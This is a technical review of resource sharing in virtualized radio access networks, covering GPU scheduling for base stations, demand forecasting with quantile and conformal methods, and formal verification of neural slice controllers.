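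Before a DU lets a phone transmit, it sends CloudRIC a provisional grant with the number of resource blocks, the coding scheme and the signal quality. A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning approves all, some or none of the blocks, in steps of a tenth, based on the state of the queues. Other neural networks estimate how long each processor would take to decode the transmission and how much energy it would use. CloudRIC discards every processor whose estimated waiting and decoding time comes within 10% of the deadline, then picks the remaining one with the lowest estimated energy use. If none remains, it is evidently meant to fall back on the fastest processor, but the printed pseudocode selects from an empty list.

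An underestimated decoding time can cause a missed deadline, whereas an overestimate only wastes some capacity. Lo Schiavo and colleagues therefore trained the time estimators to penalize underestimates ten times as heavily as overestimates, using a version of the quantile loss that traffic forecasters also use. Only 1.5% of the resulting estimates were too low, compared with 53% for an identical network trained on absolute error.

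CloudRIC met 99.999% of deadlines of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds at every traffic level tested. With the 1-millisecond deadline, the 99.999th percentile of processing time lay between 0.73 and 0.99 milliseconds. A variant that shared the processors the same way but could not reduce the grants had a 99.999th percentile of 2.92 milliseconds under moderate traffic, so CloudRIC needed to limit the load to meet the 1-millisecond deadline this reliably.

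Compared with using one accelerator per DU, energy efficiency improved threefold and cost efficiency fifteenfold on average. Both figures depend on an industry baseline that the researchers simulated using measurements of their own GPU. They also simulated the radios and phones, but they decoded real signals on real processors. They excluded the servers' energy use and purchase price from the calculation. The cost advantage also grows with the number of DUs that share a server, so an operator with only a few DUs at a site would gain much less.

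When CloudRIC gives a phone a smaller grant, the phone has to keep its remaining data for later, which could delay a slice with a strict latency target even if every decoding task finishes on time. On average, CloudRIC delivered 98.7% of the throughput that an exhaustive search with perfect knowledge could achieve, but the figure could be lower for one slice at a busy moment. The agent that sets the grants also learns on the live system, where it receives a penalty when a transmission misses its deadline or comes too close to it. Training took up to 50,000 transmissions, which was less than four seconds in one busy scenario.

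### Surviving a late task: Nuberu

*Nuberu* (Garcia-Aviles, Garcia-Saavedra and colleagues, 2021) redesigns the DU so that phones stay connected when data processing runs late. In a conventional DU, the tasks for each 1-millisecond subframe run in sequence and must finish within about 3 milliseconds. If decoding a phone's data takes too long, the DU fails to send its next subframe on time. That subframe carries the signals that keep phones synchronised, so a delay in decoding one user's data can disconnect every user.

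Nuberu moves the encoding and decoding of data into separate threads and sets an internal deadline. In the prototype, the main thread stops waiting 1.3 milliseconds before the subframe is due and builds the subframe from whatever data is ready. If none is ready, it sends a "minimum viable subframe" containing just the synchronisation and control signals. Data that is finished too late goes into a buffer for a later subframe.

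Data from phones poses an extra difficulty because the DU must promptly tell a phone whether to resend. When decoding is unfinished, Nuberu uses the decoder's intermediate values to predict whether it will succeed. With the paper's preferred setting, the predictions were right 99% of the time and wrongly indicated success in about 0.1% of cases, which higher protocol layers had to repair. Nuberu also limits new transmissions when the processors fall behind. Its rule, borrowed from internet congestion control, raises the limit by three resource blocks per subframe and cuts it by 10% at signs of congestion.

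The prototype ran on five slow cores without an accelerator. It reached about 95% of the maximum throughput with about 80% less computing capacity than the conventional design needed to perform at its best. When two other DUs competed for the same cores, the conventional design's downlink throughput fell to 27% of its maximum and its uplink collapsed. Nuberu kept its full downlink throughput with as many as ten competing DUs.

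This design leaves much less to verify. The connection no longer depends on decoding time, which varies with traffic and signal quality, but on a short list of control tasks whose running time Garcia-Aviles and colleagues measured as nearly constant. Classical analysis is more likely to work on such tasks, but it would still have to show that the main thread gets a core when it needs one, and the paper supports that only with experiments. A minimum viable subframe also carries no user data, so it can keep an emergency caller connected to the network but cannot carry the call itself.

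### Sharing GPUs with AI workloads

Recent research has largely moved from CPU cores to GPUs, because suppliers now offer base-station software that runs all signal processing on GPUs. The programs sharing the hardware have also changed, from web servers and databases to large language models.

A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of arithmetic units that software can divide among programs. Until recently, changing this division took too long to keep up with the traffic. *Weaver* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that older mechanisms take between 0.3 and 7 seconds to change it, while a newer one called Green Contexts takes about 10 microseconds. This is fast enough to adjust the base station's share in every slot, much as Concordia does with cores.

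In *Beaver*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2026) use this to build what is effectively Concordia's successor for GPUs. For each slot, a model predicts the smallest number of multiprocessors that can finish the work in time. V cell types and C cells give V^C combinations, too many to measure in advance, so they measured only groups of identical cells and combined the fitted parameters to predict mixed groups. A group of 20 demanding cells needed 72 of the GPU's 132 multiprocessors.

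Interference has also changed form. Even when the base station and the other program ran on separate multiprocessors, they shared the GPU's memory, and up to 99.8% of slots missed their deadlines alongside the most memory-intensive programs. Beaver addresses this by rewriting the other program's compiled code to pause its memory traffic when the base station needs the memory most.

Yao and colleagues describe their 1.5-millisecond deadline as hard, but their main result is that 99.9% of slots meet it. This allows one miss in 1,000 slots, a hundred times as many as the Concordia and CloudRIC targets allow. They also report no misses when replaying recorded cellular traffic, which is encouraging but has the same limits as any other test run without misses. The language model sharing the GPU kept 74% of its normal throughput.

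Xue and colleagues are sceptical of relying on predictions from outside the base station, because an overestimate starves the other program and an underestimate can cause a missed deadline. Their system works inside the radio scheduler and evens out the base station's demand for the GPU, an approach closer to CloudRIC's. They also came nearer than most to a worst-case measurement by running the decoder across the full range of coding schemes and resource-block counts and forcing it to perform ten rounds every time. The slowest configuration took about 700 microseconds, within a typical 1-millisecond deadline. Fixing the number of rounds removes the largest source of variation that depends on the signal, but repeated measurement cannot rule out a slower run caused by the hardware.

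Recent work still uses prediction. *ScaleRAN* (2026) reports that predictive partitioning of a GPU preserves the base station's timing, and *Eunoia* (2026) calls for a framework that tracks the base station's GPU demand at sub-millisecond intervals. Research also continues on base stations that run on ordinary processors. *ALARM* (2026) tries to reduce their power consumption, because the usual power-saving mechanisms take 10 milliseconds or more to react and operators often restrict or disable them. *An intensive vRAN deployment with OpenAirInterface* (2026) reports from its own installation that sharing an accelerator is still difficult in practice.

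The older results therefore describe the problem better than they describe current equipment. Base stations still leave much of their hardware idle, even though the processors are entirely different from those of 2021. Xue and colleagues put the unused GPU capacity at 40 to 85%. Demand still changes from slot to slot, and competing programs still slow the base station down. Concordia's running times and its 70% figure do not transfer to a GPU, and neither do its trees, which were trained on particular tasks running on a particular kind of processor. An operator can train new trees on new measurements, but a classical analysis would need a new model of the machine, which would be very hard to build for a GPU running someone else's compiled code.

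## Forecasting demand and reserving capacity

Concordia predicts running times for transmissions that the scheduler has already assigned. Before traffic arrives, however, an operator must decide whether to start another server, lend radio capacity to a slice or switch off a cell. These decisions require a forecast of demand over the next seconds, hours or days, and a rule for turning it into reserved capacity.

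Reserving capacity for the forecast average load leaves too little for the peaks. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Virtualized O-RAN Platforms*, Aslan, Iosifidis and colleagues (2024) recorded the load of a working network in Frankfurt and found that it fluctuated within milliseconds. The controller in that paper assigns work to servers only once every 1 to 10 seconds, so each assignment has to cover the busiest milliseconds of the interval.

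For a pool of computers, the operator also has to convert traffic into processor load. Tran and colleagues fitted a straight line to measurements from their testbed:

processor use (%) = 0.6237 × data rate (Mbit/s) + 21.35.

A forecast of 50 Mbit/s for one cell translates to 52.5% of the processor. Two cells carrying 25 Mbit/s each would need almost 74% between them because the constant term applies to each cell, so the operator needs a forecast for each cell and not only for the total. The line underestimates processor use at the highest throughput. The densest setting with 100 resource blocks carries about 100 Mbit/s, according to the paper, and the line gives 84% instead of the measured 88%.

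### Forecasts for C-RAN and O-RAN

An early design for C-RAN comes from Xu, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Traffic Prediction with Scalable Gaussian Process*. A Gaussian process treats the traffic at any set of times as jointly normally distributed. The designer supplies a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the traffic at any two times. Here it reflects weekly cycles, daily cycles and irregular short-term deviations. The forecast for a future hour is then

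μ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where y holds the past measurements, K their covariances with each other, k their covariances with the future hour, and σ² the variance of the noise. A similar formula gives the variance of the forecast, so the model supplies a measure of its own uncertainty.

Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Xu and colleagues therefore divided the measurements among the pool's processing units, which train together and combine their forecasts. With 700 hourly measurements, using four units cut the training time from 16.8 seconds to 1.1 but made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

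The data were hourly counts of resource blocks used at 3,072 base stations in three southern Chinese cities in September 2015. Most cells had fewer than ten active users an hour, so Xu and colleagues merged them into 360 clusters, which smooths the traffic and makes it easier to predict. The undivided model's average error was about 3.5% one hour ahead and 4.3% ten hours ahead. Over the same range, the error rose from 4% to 8% for a seasonal ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extrapolates recent values and repeating patterns. It rose from 5.2% to 6.8% for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next.

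"Verification" in the paper's full title refers to these experiments on recorded data. The paper does give a mathematical guarantee, but only for how quickly the algorithm that weights the units' forecasts converges. Xu and colleagues say only that most of the actual variation fell inside the model's 95% intervals.

*Enhancing Cloud-Native Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Forecasting Techniques in O-RAN* (Kasuluru, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) puts a forecaster into an rApp. The forecaster uses a tenant's past use of resource blocks to predict its use over the next 24 hours, where a tenant is a customer with its own share of the network. For each time step, the forecaster outputs a set of percentiles from the 1st to the 99th. A "decision engine" turns these into a single number of blocks, and an "actuator" sends that number to the DU.

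Kasuluru and colleagues compared an LSTM that predicts a single value with three probabilistic models: a simple feed-forward network, DeepAR (a recurrent network from Amazon that outputs a probability distribution) and a Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind language models. All were trained on simulated traffic.

| Model | Mean squared error, 2 weeks of training data | Mean squared error, 20 weeks |
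|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 59.7 | 51.2 |
| Simple feed-forward | 6.75 | 1.38 |
| DeepAR | 5.85 | 0.003 |
| Transformer | 9.25 | 0.009 |

The paper's text gives 0.03 and 0.09 for the last two models at 20 weeks, ten times the values in its table. Either way, the typical error over a day would be a fraction of one resource block, which suggests that the simulated traffic repeats almost exactly. The LSTM had only one unit, so its poor result is weak evidence about LSTMs in general.

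A more serious gap for reserving capacity is that the comparison does not test whether demand stays below the 99th percentile 99% of the time, because Kasuluru and colleagues averaged the percentiles at each time step before computing the error. They also do not specify the decision engine's logic. In any case, the engine could not read a 99.999% reservation from the forecast, because the highest percentile is the 99th.

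### Average errors and peaks

A model can miss every peak and still have a small average error. *TUBO* (2026), which concerns wide-area networks, defines a burst as demand more than 2.576 standard deviations above the mean. In GEANT, a European research network, 1.29% of the measurements were bursts, so a model that was perfect except during bursts would be right almost 99% of the time. Under a normal distribution, only 0.5% of values would lie that far above the mean, so an interval based on that distribution would have too low an upper bound. Bursts are less extreme in a cell than in a wide-area network, because a cell cannot use more resource blocks than it has, but the same reasoning applies.

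Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Spatiotemporal-Frequency Fusion with Peak Enhancement for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, observe that a network trained on regular traffic tends to smooth out rare spikes. To address this, their model has a separate branch that receives the change since the previous step and the gap between the recent maximum and the recent average. Another branch receives hourly counts of news items and events. On traffic from Milan, the model's mean absolute error was 2.29, compared with 3.93 for the best of nine other methods. Both figures are averages over all hours, so the improvement at the spikes could be larger or smaller.

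Masrur, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AT&T, provide the best recent evidence from a commercial network in *PRB-RUPFormer*. Their Transformer forecasts the share of resource blocks that will be free on each of a base station's 21 carriers (separate frequency channels). They used about six months of 4G data in 15-minute intervals and held back the last 15 days for testing. The model outputs the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so 80% of true values should fall between the outer two.

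The 80% prediction interval contained the actual value 81.7% of the time in a seven-day forecast averaged over all carriers at one site, and 89.8% of the time in a one-day forecast for one carrier at a more volatile site. Masrur and colleagues call such results well calibrated, although an 80% interval that contains 90% of the values is wider than it needs to be. About ten of the day's 96 fifteen-minute periods fell outside the interval. These misses would do no harm if scattered through the night, but if they came in a row in the evening, they would mean two and a half hours of bad forecasts. The paper notes that free capacity at this site dropped sharply at peak hours but gives no separate hit rate for them.

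Foundation models are a newer approach, in which developers train one large model on varied time series and then adapt it to each task. *MobiGPT* (2025) proposes one for mobile traffic, app use and radio channels. Panitsas and Tassiulas (2026), in *A Family of Open Time-Series Foundation Models for the Radio Access Network*, assembled 355,000 time series to train theirs. They found that no forecasting method was best in every case. A plain LSTM had a lower squared error than their model on two of five datasets at every forecast length, and a higher one on the other three. Foundation models can do worse without adaptation. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), six of them were less accurate than a linear model and a simple seasonal forecast at predicting requests to Huawei's cloud service. Those requests resemble the processor load of a shared pool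 more than city-wide traffic does, though they are not radio data.

### Choosing how much to reserve

Reserving too little capacity usually costs an operator more than reserving too much. *Multivariate, Multi-step, and Spatiotemporal Traffic Prediction for NextG Network Slicing* (2023) points out that common training objectives, such as mean squared error, penalize shortfalls and surpluses equally, so the trained models produce both about equally often.

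Let r be the reservation and D the demand. Each unit of shortfall costs c_u, and each unit that stands unused costs c_o. If the operator raises r by one small unit, the extra unit saves c_u when demand exceeds r and wastes c_o otherwise. Raising r therefore pays as long as

c_u · P(D > r) > c_o · P(D ≤ r).

The two sides are equal, and the expected cost is lowest, when

P(D ≤ r) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

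If the penalty for a missing resource block is 99 times the penalty for an idle one, the best reservation is the 0.99 quantile of demand, the level that demand exceeds only 1% of the time. A target of meeting demand 99.999% of the time corresponds to a penalty ratio of 99,999 to 1.

A model can learn this quantile directly through the pinball loss, which Masrur and colleagues use. For a quantile q, a prediction ŷ and a true value y, the loss is

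q(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

With q = 0.99, the pinball loss is 9.9 for a prediction 10 blocks too low and 0.1 for one 10 blocks too high. This loss equals the operator's cost divided by c_u + c_o, so minimising one also minimises the other. An operator who forecasts free capacity in order to lend out spare blocks should instead use a low quantile, because overestimating what is free causes the shortfall.

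The rule assumes that damage is proportional to the shortfall. Many contracts instead impose a fixed penalty for each violation. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) uses a loss of this type, with a nearly constant cost for a violation and a growing cost for unused capacity. If each violation costs a fixed amount V, the best reservation r satisfies V · f(r) = c_o · P(D ≤ r), where f is the probability density of demand. The best quantile then depends on the shape of the demand distribution as well as the costs.

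In *PCDT*, Sengendo, Kassler and Granelli (2026) use explicit costs to turn a forecast into a reservation. Their controller manages one busy cell in ten-minute steps, with traffic scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each unit of reserved capacity costs 1 whether or not anyone uses it, each unit of shortfall costs 8, and each unit of change in the reservation costs 0.3. If we ignore the cost of changes, an extra unit is worth reserving as long as the chance of needing it exceeds 1 in 8. The best reservation is therefore the 0.875 quantile of demand, so these weights would accept a shortfall in one interval out of eight, which is far too often for emergency traffic.

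The controller does not estimate that quantile. It forecasts one value for each of the next six steps, takes the larger of their 95th percentile and the last observed load, and adds a small margin that grows with the spread of the six values. Sengendo and colleagues describe this as uncertainty-aware, but the spread only measures how much the forecast load varies during the hour. If the model wrongly predicts a constant load, the spread is zero and the margin is at its smallest.

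The test used a single cell and compared the controller with a fixed reservation, a rule that followed the previous load, and a hand-written threshold rule. Of these three baselines, only the threshold rule avoided a shortfall. The controller reserved half as much capacity on average as the threshold rule and halved the total cost. A linear model consistently beat a small neural network as the forecaster.

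### Conformal prediction

A quantile from a trained model is an estimate and can be wrong. Conformal prediction adds a margin based on the model's past errors, and its guarantee holds even if the model is poor. *Learning Cellular Network Connection Quality with Conformal* (2024) applies split conformal prediction to measurements of cellular connections.

The engineer first trains the model and then sets it aside unchanged. The next step is to run it on n further cases that it did not learn from and record the error in each. For a reservation, the relevant error is demand minus forecast, because only demand above the forecast causes a shortfall. If the allowed miss rate is α, the engineer sorts the errors and picks the one in position

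k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reservation is the forecast plus that error. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 blocks and the model forecasts 60, the operator reserves 72.

The proof extends the ranking argument used for Concordia's stored running times. If the new case and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the new error is no larger than the k-th smallest of the earlier errors with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a less accurate model has larger errors and so requires a larger reservation.

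If k is n + 1, no recorded error is large enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ (1 − α)/α. At the 99.999% level, that means at least 99,999 cases.

| Target | Cases needed | One-minute samples | 15-minute samples | Hourly samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 1.7 hours | 25 hours | 4 days |
| 99.9% | 999 | 17 hours | 10 days | 42 days |
| 99.999% | 99,999 | 69 days | 2.9 years | 11.4 years |

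The 15 days that Masrur and colleagues kept for testing contain 1,440 intervals per carrier, enough for a target of 99.93% at most.

At the minimum sample size, the margin equals the largest recorded error, so a single unusual event can set it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. The largest of 99,999 independent errors falls below the true 99.999% level with probability 0.99999^99,999, or about 37%. More than a third of engineers who followed the procedure correctly would therefore get a miss rate above the target. Reducing that share to 5% takes about 300,000 samples, or 208 days of one-minute data.

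The guarantee averages over busy and quiet times. A bound that holds 99% of the time during 20 quiet hours and 45% during four busy ones still holds 90% of the time over the day. The engineer could calibrate each hour of the day separately, but a 99.999% bound for each hour would require more than four and a half years of one-minute samples.

### When traffic is not exchangeable

Traffic has daily and weekly cycles, grows over the years and changes when the operator adds a cell, so the order of the measurements matters. If forecast errors grow after the calibration period, the earlier errors don't indicate how large the next may be, and the guarantee no longer holds.

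Online variants of conformal prediction drop the exchangeability assumption and keep adjusting the margin. A simple version changes it after every interval by

η(e − α),

where e is 1 if demand exceeded the reservation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With η = 10 blocks and α = 1%, a miss raises the margin by 9.9 blocks and each success lowers it by 0.1. Adding up the changes over T intervals gives

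share of misses − α = (final margin − initial margin) / (ηT).

Suppose no forecast error exceeds B in either direction. The margin then falls whenever it is above B, because there are no misses, and rises whenever it is below −B, because every interval is a miss. A margin that starts between −B and B therefore stays within a range of width 2B + η, so the share of misses approaches α however the traffic behaves.

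This restores the average over time but doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular moment. Reserving the whole cell for 99 minutes and nothing for the hundredth would also meet a 1% target. Convergence is also slow for strict targets. With B = 100 blocks and η = 10, the gap after T intervals is at most 21/T, so bringing that bound down to 1 in 100,000 takes 2.1 million intervals, or four years of one-minute samples.

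*Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses conformal prediction to reserve radio resources for urgent traffic, with a reliability guarantee that holds regardless of the predictor's quality. In its experiments, the scheduler left broadband users a larger share of the spectrum than conventional schedulers did.

### Properties a verifier could check

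Some useful requirements concern only the forecaster's inputs and outputs, so a verifier could check them without a model of future traffic.

The simplest property to verify is that the output stays within physical limits. A cell with 100 resource blocks cannot reserve −3 or 120, and a 10th percentile forecast should never exceed the 90th. The pinball loss does not enforce either condition. Sengendo and colleagues' published algorithm sets a floor of 0.02 on the reservation but no ceiling, so a sustained load of 1 would push the reservation above the cell's capacity. An engineer can fix this with one line of code that caps the output.

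Another candidate property is that raising the latest load reading never lowers the reservation. The property should cover only the latest reading, because raising an older one can sensibly lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster extends the latest trend by doubling the last load and subtracting the one before. Loads of 40 and then 50 give a forecast of 60, while loads of 45 and then 50 give 55, because the load is growing more slowly. For a linear forecaster, an engineer can check the property by looking at the sign of the latest reading's coefficient. Timing measurements by Tran and colleagues support a similar requirement for processor capacity.

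A small error in the measurements should also have only a small effect on the forecast. *Cellular Predictions on the Move* (2026) tested this on a model that predicts cell load from road traffic, adding random noise to the vehicle counts to represent a 5% error. The predictions became less accurate, but under one of the two call patterns tested, the road data still improved them by 9% to 50%. A proof would have to cover the worst combination of errors, which random noise rarely produces. In the trend example, an error of up to 5 in each reading can shift the forecast by up to 15, when the last reading is too high and the one before it too low. The same analysis is much harder for the Transformer of Masrur and colleagues, because it predicts two intervals at a time and feeds the results back in, so a one-day forecast takes 48 passes through the network.

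The papers on these RAN forecasters evaluate them by measured error and do not prove any of the three properties, though a proof may exist elsewhere.

Even together, the three properties would not show that the reservation covers demand. That also requires an assumption about how fast demand can grow. In the controller of Sengendo and colleagues, the target is always at least 0.02 above the last observed load, so the target would suffice whenever the load rises by no more than 0.02 in ten minutes. But to avoid frequent changes, the controller reserves 60% of the new target plus 40% of the previous reservation. Suppose the previous reservation was 0.10, the load has just jumped to 0.30, and the model predicts that it will stay there. The target is about 0.32, but the reservation is only 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.10 ≈ 0.23, less than the load already observed. Applying this smoothing only when the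 reservation is falling would remove the counterexample, but it would also reserve more capacity and make upward jumps larger.

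## Proving properties of a single decision

A linear forecaster has one set of coefficients to check, but a slicing controller with 64 ReLU units can have a different set for each on-off pattern of its units, and there are up to 2⁶⁴ patterns. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking these patterns one by one. A network with two units is small enough to work through each method by hand.

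Suppose a controller sets a slice's allocation y from its load x₁ and its channel quality x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 2, at (1, 0) |
| Off | On | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 | 3, at (1, 1) |
| On | On | 5x₁ + x₂ − 3 | 3, at (1, 1) |

The allocation can therefore never exceed 3. A verifier must prove such limits for networks whose tables would be too long to write out.

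### Three ways to search a network

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) uses Gurobi, Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, three verifiers that represent the main families of method.

Gurobi is a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which consist of linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) shows how to write a ReLU unit in this form. A unit with input z has an output a and a remainder s, both non-negative, such that a − s = z. A 0-or-1 switch forces s to be zero when the unit is on and a to be zero when it is off. If z is −0.3, the switch must be off, because otherwise a would be negative.

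To find the largest y, the solver first lets the switches take fractional values. This makes the problem easy to solve, but the answer may be too high. For the small network, it is 4. The solver then fixes the first switch, which gives an upper limit on y of 3 with the first unit off and 3.5 with it on. In the second case, it also fixes the second switch and gets 2 for one setting and 3 for the other. The maximum is therefore 3, and the solver doesn't need to check the two patterns with the first unit off separately.

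Marabou uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether y can reach 3.2. A search of this kind can start by treating the units' outputs as free variables within known limits. It might produce the input (1, 0) with unit outputs of 1 and 0.5, which would make y equal to 3.5. But the second unit's input is zero there, so its output should be 0. Marabou tries to reduce such mismatches, and splits the problem into cases when it cannot remove them. If the second unit is off, y is at most 2. If it is on, the search finds a similar mismatch in the first unit, and splitting on that unit limits y to 3 in both cases. Every case rules out 3.2, so the answer is UNSAT.

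Alpha-Beta-CROWN combines branching with bound propagation, which passes limits through the network layer by layer. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1 and y is at most 2 + 3 = 5. This limit is sound but loose, because the two units cannot both output 1 for the same input. Branching divides the input range and repeats the calculation on each part. For x₂ between 0 and 0.5, the units output at most 1 and 0.5, so y is at most 3.5. For x₂ between 0.5 and 1, they output at most 0.5 and 1, so y is at most 4. The limit for the full input range is therefore 4.

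Narrower strips give better limits. If each strip of x₂ has width h, the highest limit is 3 + 2h. To prove that y never exceeds 3.1, a verifier that keeps halving every strip needs 32 strips, while one that halves only the strips whose limit is still too high needs nine. Neither can prove a limit of exactly 3 by halving, because the last strip always leaves a small excess. Branching on whether a unit is on or off removes the excess.

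Alpha-Beta-CROWN also uses tighter bounds than these plain intervals. A unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1 never outputs more than (z + 1)/2. Substituting this bound for both units gives y ≤ 2.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which proves without any splitting that y is at most 4.

### Properties that compare two inputs

A slice needs more blocks to carry the same load over a poor channel, so a sensible rule for the small controller is that a worse channel never lowers the allocation. The controller breaks this rule when x₁ = 1 and x₂ drops from 0.8 to 0.6, because the allocation falls from 2·0.2 + 3·0.8 = 2.8 to 2·0.4 + 3·0.6 = 2.6. It falls because x₂ has a positive coefficient in both rows of the table where the second unit is on.

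Earlier verification of learned network controllers mostly dealt with point properties, which concern the neighbourhood of one fixed input. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska measured within minutes how resistant a network is to manipulated inputs by calculating the smallest change to a given input that alters the output. whiRL, a tool by Eliyahu and colleagues, checks safety under fixed extreme conditions.

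Point properties can easily miss a fault. The small controller obeys the channel rule when each value is within 0.05 of the input (0.6, 0.2), but that check doesn't cover (1, 0.8). Someone must also choose the points, which is harder for reinforcement learning than for image recognition because nobody knows in advance how many resource blocks are right for a particular network state, whereas a labelled photograph comes with a correct answer.

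Zangooei and colleagues instead verify symbolic properties, which cover whole ranges of inputs. They write them all in one form:

for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, X is the set of permitted inputs, and s is a change to the input, with a lower and an upper limit for each component. f compares the policy's actions before and after the change, and d is the tolerance. For the channel rule, s lowers x₂ by up to 0.2 and leaves x₁ unchanged, while f is the allocation before the change minus the allocation after it. The allocation drops by at most 0.6, for example when the input changes from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0.8), so the property holds with d = 0.6 and fails with d = 0.5.

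The channel rule is a monotonicity property, meaning that when one input moves in a given direction, the action should not move the wrong way by more than d. For an action that should rise with an input, f must therefore be π(x) − π(x + s). The paper's general definition reverses this difference, which would limit increases, but its later congestion controller example has the correct order.

In a robustness property, every input can shift by up to ε in either direction, and f is the absolute difference between the two actions. The property expresses the expectation that measurement noise, or a slightly falsified report from a phone, should not change the allocation much. The same formula can compare two policies, so an operator could use it to look for network states in which a learned controller differs sharply from a trusted rule.

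### Two copies and a list of pairs

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues built diffRL, a tool that combines two copies of the same network into a single larger one. One copy receives x and the other x + s, and the verifier searches over x and s together. The copies must be analysed jointly because the small controller's allocation ranges from 0 to 3, so separate limits on each copy would show only that their outputs differ by at most 3. The true maximum difference for the channel rule is 0.6.

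Controllers that choose among fixed levels are harder to verify. The network outputs a score for each level, and the controller picks the level with the highest score. The highest-scoring level varies across the input range, and neural network verifiers do not handle that choice directly. In the 2023 paper, Zangooei and colleagues encoded the choice with extra integer variables. The interfaces of Marabou and CROWN did not accept these variables, so only Gurobi could run the queries.

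diffRL avoids the extra variables by listing every pair of levels that the property forbids. For each forbidden pair (i, j), it asks whether some permitted x and s satisfy

Lᵢ(x) ≥ Lₜ(x) and Lⱼ(x + s) ≥ Lₜ(x + s) for every level t,

where L denotes the scores. These are ordinary linear conditions on the outputs, which all three verifiers accept. The property fails exactly when at least one forbidden pair is possible, so the split adds no approximation. Ties are a small exception, because the conditions let either of two equal scores count as the highest, while the deployed program picks only one of them. A counterexample could therefore depend on a tie that the program resolves harmlessly, but an UNSAT answer is valid however it resolves ties.

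The number of queries depends on the number of levels and the tolerance. Zangooei and colleagues report 6 queries per monotonicity property for Pensieve, a controller that chooses among six video bitrates. For a slice controller, they report 28 queries with 15 levels and 105 with 30. Readers can infer from these counts how they apply the tolerance.

| Controller | Levels | d | Pairs that differ by d or more | Pairs that differ by more than d |
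|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Slice controller | 15 | 8 | 28 | 21 |
| Slice controller | 30 | 16 | 105 | 91 |

The formula permits a difference equal to d, but the reported counts match only if a difference of exactly d is treated as a violation. A proof under this stricter reading establishes slightly more than the formula requires, and some reported counterexamples satisfy the formula as printed.

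Robustness forbids jumps in both directions, so it needs twice as many queries (12, 56 and 210). Many of them are nearly redundant, because if a small change moves the allocation from level 3 to level 29, the reverse change moves it from 29 back to 3. This symmetry can fail only for inputs at the edge of the permitted range. A count of robustness violations may therefore include most faults twice.

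### Results for a slice controller

The cellular system in the study is CMARS, which shares a cell's resource blocks among a changing number of slices. Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues designed it in *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each slice has its own agent, and the agents decide one after another. Training aims to use as few blocks as possible while keeping violations of each slice's SLA below a threshold. In simulation with a varying number of slices, CMARS had 8% fewer SLA violations than competing methods and used 19% fewer resources.

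The agent's network has 19 inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1. They include the recent rate of SLA violations, the signal-to-noise ratio of the slice's users, the blocks still available and summary figures for the other slices. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues examined four versions, with two or three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and 15 or 30 allocation levels. The smallest has about 2,200 weights and biases, and the largest about 3,700.

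They checked three properties:

- *Contention-aware allocation*: when demand from other slices rises, this slice's allocation should not rise.
- *Channel compensation*: when the channel gets worse, the allocation should not fall.
- *Robustness*: when all the inputs change slightly, the allocation should not change much in either direction.

Each input could change by at most 0.01, which is 0.4 decibels if, for example, the signal-to-noise input spans 40 decibels. The tolerance d was 8 for the versions with 15 levels and 16 for those with 30. With these tolerances, a 1% change in the measurements can shift more than 40% of the cell's capacity without counting as a violation, so a proof of robustness excludes only drastic jumps, and every violation found is serious.

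Each verifier had 600 seconds per query, after which the result was "unknown". A version with 30 levels requires 420 queries for the three properties, so a verifier that ran them in sequence and timed out on every one would take 70 hours. To help Gurobi, Zangooei and colleagues first used bound propagation to find units that are always on or always off, since these need no binary variable. They also modified Alpha-Beta-CROWN to use the conditions on the outputs while it splits the input range. Splitting the inputs worked better than splitting on the state of the units, which is plausible because the network has 19 inputs but at least 128 units, counting both copies.

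Gurobi was the only verifier that settled every query for the two-layer versions, but it ran out of time on some queries for the three-layer versions. Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi in the three-layer version with 15 levels. With 30 levels, the two verifiers found equally many violations, but Gurobi proved more queries safe. Alpha-Beta-CROWN settled every query for that version. In most versions, it proved more queries safe than Marabou but found fewer violations.

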